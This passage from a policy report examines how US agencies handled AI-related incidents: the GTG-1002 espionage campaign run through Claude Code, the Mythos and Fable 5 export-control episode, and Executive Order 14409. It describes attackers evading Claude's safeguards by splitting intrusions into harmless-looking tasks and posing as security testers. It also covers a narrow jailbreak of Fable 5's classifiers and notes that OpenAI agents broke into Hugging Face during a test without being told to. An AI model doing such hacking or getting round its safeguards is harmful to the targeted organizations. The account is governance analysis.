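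The playbook covers cybersecurity, so it is less useful for other warnings about AI. If a thief copies a developer's model, the company can look up what to tell CISA. But the playbook has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that the company's own tests show can write attacks on water-treatment plants, and it doesn't assign anyone to assess a model that deceives its testers.

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reports that CISA has since set up ANCHOR-CI, a body for sharing information with infrastructure companies. In February 2026, administration officials announced that they were developing a framework for collaboration on AI security.

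### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic calls the group behind the attacks GTG-1002. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes targets that included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The attackers succeeded in a handful of cases.

The attackers built their operation around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on its own. They broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defenses, which was plausible because companies do hire people to attack their networks in this way. The table shows how the attackers and the model divided the work.

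| Stage | What the people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Selected the organizations and set up the attack system | Very little |
| Scouting | Gave general directions | Mapped the networks of several targets at once |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them |
| Moving through the network | Approved access to especially sensitive systems | Collected passwords and tested where they worked |
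| Taking data | Approved what to keep | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Apparently passed access on to other teams | Wrote detailed notes on the attack |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. In a preliminary estimate given to Congress in December 2025, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, compared the result to a ten-person team with one human manager. His estimate appears in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

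Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Most of the attempted break-ins failed. The attackers relied mainly on open-source security tools, and Graham said they used no fundamentally new techniques.

Some outside experts doubted Anthropic's account of how little the people did. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* (2025) reports that they questioned how far the attackers had relied on human expertise to plan the work, guide the model and check its results. Others wanted more technical detail to prepare their own defenses. Anthropic's percentages come from its own analysis of activity on its service. A day after publishing its announcement, the company corrected its claim that Claude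 made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The dispute over how much of the work Claude did matters a great deal for estimating how dangerous the next such campaign might be, but much less for deciding which agency should respond. Whether people did a tenth of the work or half of it, they chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so the campaign was an attack rather than a control incident.

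### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. One of its automated monitoring systems flagged the activity, and its staff began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days they banned the attackers' accounts, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. According to Graham, Anthropic also gave technical traces of the attacks to other AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. Anthropic disclosed the campaign to the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

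Anthropic did not name the authorities in its report, nor did Graham in his opening statement to Congress. They could have been the FBI, CISA, an intelligence agency, foreign governments or some combination. If Anthropic told any relevant US agency, PPD-41 required that agency to alert the others quickly. Without names and dates, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or how long the government had the information before the public did.

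Anthropic's ten-day response ended just before the 2015 information-sharing law expired, and it published its report the day after Congress revived the law. If Anthropic had detected the attack a few weeks later, it would have been responding after the law had lapsed. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the law affected its decisions, but another company's lawyers might have advised waiting to share information until it was back in force.

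### What the agencies and Congress did

A limited search found no public statement by the FBI or CISA about the campaign, though one may exist. Without such a statement, the public account of the response comes almost entirely from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic did not mention a coordination group in its report. The agencies' silence is weak evidence that they did nothing, because investigators of foreign espionage often have good reasons for secrecy.

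In another case, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which uses one model's answers to train another. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes their joint advisory. The American developers were the victims.

On 26 November, within two weeks of the Anthropic campaign's disclosure, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its leaders wrote that the campaign showed what a well-resourced, state-sponsored group could do with commercially available American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards and responded rapidly. They also saw a risk to cloud companies, since attackers could use similar methods against large cloud systems or from inside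 them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), the hearing would be the first at which an Anthropic executive discussed the campaign before Congress.

Graham testified on 17 December, alongside a Google security executive, the head of a company that sells protection against quantum computers, and a cybersecurity investor. No federal agency sent a witness. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said he hoped CISA officials would appear soon, and complained that the agency had lost hundreds of employees that year. Josh Brecheen, the Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, wanted federal agencies to share threat information faster with one another and with companies.

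Graham asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the government for sharing signs of misuse, like those that already exist for critical infrastructure. He asked eleven months after CISA published its playbook, which suggests that Anthropic did not consider the existing arrangements sufficient. He also asked Congress to write CAISI's model testing into law. That would help the government learn what a model can do before attackers use it, but it would not establish whom a developer should call once an attack had begun.

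### Why this case is the easiest to assign

The campaign fits the 2016 division of labor because people chose to carry out an illegal attack. The FBI can try to identify the operators, and prosecutors can seek subpoenas and warrants for Anthropic's records of the accounts. Intent should not be hard to show, since the operators approved the intrusions themselves. Arresting people who work for the Chinese state is far harder, but the government can still bring charges or impose sanctions.

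CISA would also have a clear job helping the victims, though perhaps a smaller one than the headlines implied. Graham described the targets as systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies, and Anthropic has not published a list. CISA could help an American company that asked, and could warn others about the same weaknesses, but a foreign ministry would normally turn to its own government.

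In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. CISA could have helped Hugging Face just as it could help the victim of an attack run by people, but no person had told these agents to attack. To find a culprit, the FBI would have had to investigate the developer's decisions and the model's behavior instead of an outside attacker.

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic was the first to learn of the attack. No federal rule on AI misuse required it to tell an agency, and CIRCIA's rule probably would not have either, had it been in force. Anthropic had the best evidence of how the attackers used Claude, while the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies had the expertise to judge the intrusions and trace the group responsible. The FBI could compel the production of evidence through the courts. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts without being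 compelled to.

If Anthropic had banned the accounts and told no one, the government might have seen only a few separate break-ins, or none. Such cases are no longer rare. Malpedia, an online catalog of malware research, attaches 37 group labels to the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The FBI and CISA have clear roles in responding to groups like these, but they depend on developers to tell them that an AI model was involved.

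## A dangerous cyber capability found before release: Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic warned federal officials about its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. No known attacker had yet exploited the danger. No agency was responsible for deciding what should happen next. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and several White House offices all took part, and in June Commerce effectively forced two later models of the same family off the market.

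### What Anthropic reported and whom it told

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model had within weeks found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about (ITPro). One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another, 16 years old, was in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Some of the flaws were in "every major operating system and web browser", according to a company statement quoted by Defense One (2026).

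These figures come from Anthropic, but it gave the model to companies that could check them. Its program, Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then added about 40 more software companies. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own products before criminals had a comparable tool. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", according to Fortune (2026).

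Anthropic says it briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company received the model. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that the briefings covered both attack and defense, and that Anthropic's discussions included CISA. A company official told Defense One that they also included CAISI. No federal rule required these briefings or discussions, so the government could have first learned about Mythos from the press.

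### Which agencies had the model

A briefing could tell an agency what Anthropic had found, but the agency needed access to the model to check the claims or look for flaws in its own systems. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, reports that three weeks after the announcement, the NSA and CAISI had access and CISA did not, while the White House was still negotiating with Anthropic. The Treasury was also seeking access, according to a Bloomberg report that Axios cites.

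The NSA's access was awkward for its parent department. The Department of Defense had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that a judge had blocked the label by the time of the announcement, while the lawsuit continued. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Department officials were still insisting that the company was a risk.

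Without access to the model, CISA could give only limited help to the owners of power plants and water systems. It could pass on what Anthropic had told it, but it could not use the model to look for flaws in the kind of software a small water utility runs. None of the reports explains why CISA was left out. It may have lacked people to use the model, having lost about a third of its staff over the previous year, or the White House negotiations may not have reached it. Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, asked at a conference in April whether the national cyber director's office and "what is left at CISA" could seize the moment.

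CAISI was better placed because it had the model and people who knew how to test it. But it had no part in deciding who else should get Mythos Preview, a question senior officials took up themselves.

### Who led in the spring

Accounts differ on who was in charge. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leading the response. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, say Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading it. Nobody published a division of duties, so both accounts may be accurate for different parts of the work.

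According to Horizon, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the chief executives of major AI and technology companies about model security in the run-up to the announcement. On the day of the announcement, Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks, which fell within the Treasury's ordinary job. But flaws in every major operating system also affect hospitals, railways and government offices, and the Treasury has no comparable relationship with those.

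Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, does not normally handle AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) attributes her involvement to Bessent's concerns about the banks. On 17 April she and Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*, and the likely outcome was access for civilian agencies but not the Defense Department.

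The administration also began to influence which companies could use the model, without issuing any order. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting, Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials thought might have links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

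The episode reportedly damaged national security officials' trust in Anthropic. According to the Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models in June.

### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public. To stop ordinary customers from using Fable 5 for hacking, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak,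 meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower one. With the right prompting, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this account, and said Jassy had stressed his concern about every company's frontier models.

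The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, according to a source familiar with the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required it to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, according to a Dawn report based on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw.

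Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Export controls do not apply to Americans in the United States, but the letter still cut off their access because Anthropic had not verified its customers' nationality and so could not keep serving only Americans. Lutnick seems to have intended this wider effect. According to an unnamed US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Amodei called to point out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

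Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which explicitly rejects mandatory licensing of new models. Critics said the export controls amounted to licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

### The legal tool and the arguments over it

Most export controls depend on published lists, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination needs a license. Commerce can act faster with an "is-informed letter," in which it privately tells one company that it needs a license for particular transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

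Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

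Mayer Brown accepts that such a risk has some basis in the public record, given what the models can reportedly do, but it questions how Commerce got from that risk to a worldwide restriction. Commerce apparently treated the model itself as controlled technology, although the Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports had covered only model weights. It also treated remote use as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau had told companies that giving foreigners remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence applies to named countries, but Lutnick's letter covered people of every foreign nationality.

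Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why export law fits frontier models poorly. The law developed around things that cross borders, but frontier models usually stay on servers in the United States, and foreign customers use them without holding a copy.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called it arbitrary to remove the models from foreign use. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the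 restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

In public, the administration defended itself by pointing to the danger more than the law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, called the issue serious but easy to resolve, and wrote that the ball was "in Anthropic's court". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

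On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they pointed out that the section of the Act he relied on also sets out an interagency process and requires public notice. They asked whether Commerce had followed these requirements, which evaluations supported the decision, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

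Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses but need not formally approve an is-informed letter. This explains how Commerce could act within a day. It also means that the departments that know the most about foreign militaries and weapons had no guaranteed say in a decision based on the risk from foreign militaries.

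Commerce lifted the controls before any reported court ruling, so the legal questions may stay open until it uses the tool again.

### How the models came back, and what CAISI's tests counted for

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington within two days. CAISI director Chris Fall and Cairncross both held technical meetings with them. Officials from the NSA, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Treasury also joined the discussions, according to Axios' sources. The first round ended in an impasse on 16 June.

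Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it does so in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to a copy of his letter reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Both models were available again the next day, though at first only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.

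Anthropic maintains that the finding was never serious. When its staff repeated the Amazon test on other models, older and less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the experts who signed the open letter also said other leading models had the same problem, and the government has not published any test that contradicts them.

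It is hard to tell how much CAISI's tests mattered, because the evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter. An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap that officials want closed. But CAISI is unlikely to have recommended taking Fable 5 off the market if it thought the original safeguards were that strong.

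Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said the assessment function belonged to CAISI. In the testimony S&P Global reports, he did not say that CAISI had advised Lutnick to impose controls. Transformer concludes that CAISI was only peripherally involved. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Fall reportedly briefed officials on the model's capabilities or was briefed on them, but that neither had much influence on the outcome.

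Most likely, CAISI's tests affected the terms on which the models returned and had little to do with their removal. An agency that can only advise could probably influence repairs, which take weeks and need technical judgment, more easily than a decision made in an afternoon. CAISI's reports might show whether this is right, but that same month the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments.

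Anthropic also accepted conditions. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for future ones, and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity". This promise goes further than any obligation Anthropic had when it discovered the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, but it binds only Anthropic, and the published wording does not name an agency to receive the reports.

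The company separately promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. Commerce has never published the standard it used in June.

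### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, and had shown its capabilities to the government in advance. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government.

This time there was no known letter and no license requirement. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", in a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

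On 3 July, after Anthropic's models had returned, GPT-5.6 was still on hold. A source told Axios that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with the government and did not know what Anthropic had negotiated. Transformer reports that the administration later approved the release, and again describes CAISI's role as peripheral. No published account describes the test that GPT-5.6 had to pass.

The law did not require OpenAI to comply with the request. But OpenAI received it while a competitor's best models were under export controls, and it must have known what Commerce could do if it refused. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said openly that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

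### Whether influence replaced procedure

Much of the press reporting on these decisions relies on anonymous sources. The table separates their claims from what official letters, testimony and Anthropic's statements support.

| Official or agency | Stated on the record or by Anthropic | Claimed by unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, Commerce | Signed the letters that imposed, eased and lifted the controls | Acted at Trump's direction |
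| Bessent, Treasury | Met Amodei in April | Took Jassy's warning; later pressed Commerce to help reopen access |
| Wiles, chief of staff | Met Amodei in April | Joined Bessent in pressing Commerce |
| Cairncross, national cyber director | His office worked with Anthropic | Led the early response; clashed with Bessent over the Treasury's role |
| NSA | Nothing specific | Used Mythos Preview; wanted export controls before Fable 5's release; rejected the first fixes |
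| CAISI | Tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Rejected the first fixes |
| CISA | Received a briefing before the April announcement | Had no access to Mythos Preview in April |

The administration can argue that it responded quickly and well. Lutnick acted one day after Jassy's warning and three days after Fable 5's release. Officials obtained better safeguards and a promise of closer cooperation, and the models were available again in under three weeks. One of Axios' sources thought Washington had involved far more agencies than a single technical problem normally would. The NSA reportedly pushed for controls before the release, which suggests that Jassy's call strengthened a concern officials already had. Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

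The response was fast, but it is doubtful that it suited the problem. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners were using to repair software. Defenders lost access to the tool for two weeks, and some foreign partners lost it for longer. Meanwhile, other companies kept selling models that could apparently do what Amazon had demonstrated.

Lutnick's decision makes more sense if officials feared that someone would soon find a worse jailbreak and unlock the full abilities of Mythos through Fable 5. That fear is reasonable and probably the best defense of the controls, but blocking Amazon's technique did not remove the risk. Anthropic says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and Commerce restored public access to Fable 5 without explaining how much remaining risk it had accepted.

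Transformer instead describes the June decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders. The way the warning traveled supports this. It reached the Treasury, which does not test AI models, because a chief executive happened to be on the phone with the White House. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objects that the government reviewed and cleared a model before launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. "Cleared" is too strong, since no agency had the power to approve or refuse the release. But the government's testers had seen the model, and there is no public sign that anyone asked them, before Lutnick sent his letter, whether Amazon's finding changed their view.

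Hardly any procedure for capability findings existed for influence to replace. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and agencies had until August to design it. The charge that influence replaced procedure is stronger for export controls, where Congress had written a process into law and Commerce acted without an interagency review. Kessler's explanation that "is-informed" letters are different may be legally correct, but it would let Commerce avoid interagency review whenever it chose to regulate one company at a time.

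Personal hostility is a less convincing explanation. Sacks and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had both attacked Anthropic publicly, and some observers suspected that Commerce had singled the company out. The delay of GPT-5.6 is evidence against that suspicion, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to limit its release. However, OpenAI received a request instead of an order, so hostility may have affected how officials treated Anthropic even if it did not cause their concern.

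Influence seems to explain the events of 11 and 12 June better than any procedure. Technical judgment mattered more afterward, when CAISI and the NSA examined the repairs.

Anthropic, the developer, learned of the problem first in April, and researchers at Amazon, a customer, learned first in June. Neither company had to tell the government, and Amazon's warning reached Bessent largely by chance. CAISI and the NSA could judge the evidence because they had the models and the staff, while CISA, at least in April, had no model to test. Commerce could compel Anthropic to cut off foreign users under a reading of the law that no court is known to have upheld. For GPT-5.6, the White House asked and OpenAI agreed, so no one had to compel the company.

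## The June 2026 orders that divided the work

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a procedure for AI models with dangerous hacking skills. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a companion document on AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned version would have made government review of new models mandatory. A later draft asked companies for voluntary access for up to 90 days, and Trump declined to sign it in May. The final version asks for up to 30 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks,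 who reportedly intervened to delay one of the drafts. He wrote that companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases", because the government's review could run alongside their final preparations.

The table gives the order's main assignments and their results.

| Task | Responsible | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding directives to protect civilian agencies' computers | CISA | 2 July | CISA issued a directive on 10 June |
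| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July |
| Classified benchmark of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Criteria and methods secret |
| Voluntary framework for access before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Finished on time, according to an official; still unpublished on 13 October |
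| Prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney general | None | Continuing |

### CISA's directives and the Treasury's clearinghouse

The first half of the order aims to secure computers before attackers get tools like Mythos. Besides issuing directives, CISA has to help state governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A small hospital might one day use such a model to find weaknesses in its own network. CISA itself had no access to Mythos Preview in April.

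On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. According to CyberScoop, agencies prioritize flaws by four criteria: whether the flaw is in a publicly exposed system, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, whether the attacker could take control of the system, and whether attackers are already using the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had said the directive would implement the executive order, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026).

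The criterion on automation fits AI well, since a model that can write and run attacks could use one flaw against thousands of targets.

The Treasury's clearinghouse opened twelve days late under the name Gold Eagle. A senior official told reporters that it would prevent duplicate reports of flaws found by AI scanning. Without coordination, a bank, a software company and the NSA might each point a powerful model at the same program, find the same flaw and send three reports to the program's volunteer maintainer. The official also said that engineers from industry and government would work on the repairs together. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House would not name the participating companies.

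The White House said in its announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts consider the government's promises overblown, though the program could still help organizations decide what to repair first. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

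Gold Eagle does not review AI models. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the order's procedure for frontier models as separate, with a different deadline.

### The benchmark and the NSA director's decision

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. In a cyber benchmark, a model might have to find a planted flaw in a program or break into a practice network. Trump assigned the classified benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly, but the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead on the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead on the voluntary framework.

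The order defines a covered frontier model only as one that crosses the benchmark's threshold. The NSA director decides whether a model meets that definition after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The Treasury and Commerce are not on that list.

The wording is unclear about whether the director only decides which models cross the threshold or also sets the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu interprets it to mean that the director does both.

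The voluntary framework is supposed to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company gives banks and software makers a model a month before selling it to everyone, the government could see it two months before the public does.

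Sacks wrote that the framework would apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to "incremental version numbers". Officials may disagree. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which sounds like an incremental version, though its hacking skills may have improved more than its name suggests.

The choice of trusted partners has also drawn criticism, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order sets no criteria for who gets it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a company does, so a utility could check whether it qualifies.

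### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials privately briefed the major AI companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of an Axios report. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the companies had not seen the details of the final version before the briefing (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). They expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way.

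The administration has not published the framework's text. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure. A company needs to know which office to contact, how long a decision takes and whether it can contest the result, and none of that would help an attacker.

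The secrecy favors the companies that attended the briefing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text released. Semafor also predicted that companies without a briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that publishes an AI policy newsletter, reports that on 3 August Senate Democrats asked for a detailed public framework. Two days later the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, announced a Freedom of Information Act request for the document.

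The White House had still not released the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

The framework initially exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. According to a WIRED report summarized by the Center for AI Safety, the White House planned in August to include them once they reach frontier-level capabilities. Britain's institute found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. Review before release matters more for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall weights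 that people have already copied.

### Whether the review is voluntary

Trump specified in the order that nothing in its section on the review authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

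The limit covers only the section on frontier models, so it did not apply to the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days later. It also did not prevent the White House from asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The administration approved the model's broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

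Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure and court review. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order established a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The two think tanks agree on this despite disagreeing about much else in AI policy.

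The evidence for their claim is from June and early July, before the framework existed. In both cases, Commerce and the White House acted outside the order, so the cases show that the government is willing to press companies, but not how it treats a company that turns down the framework. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a more modest point that seems right. Although Trump ruled out a licensing agency, he ordered the tool such an agency would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. Congress could later attach legal consequences to the result.

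### What NSPM-11 gives the national security agencies

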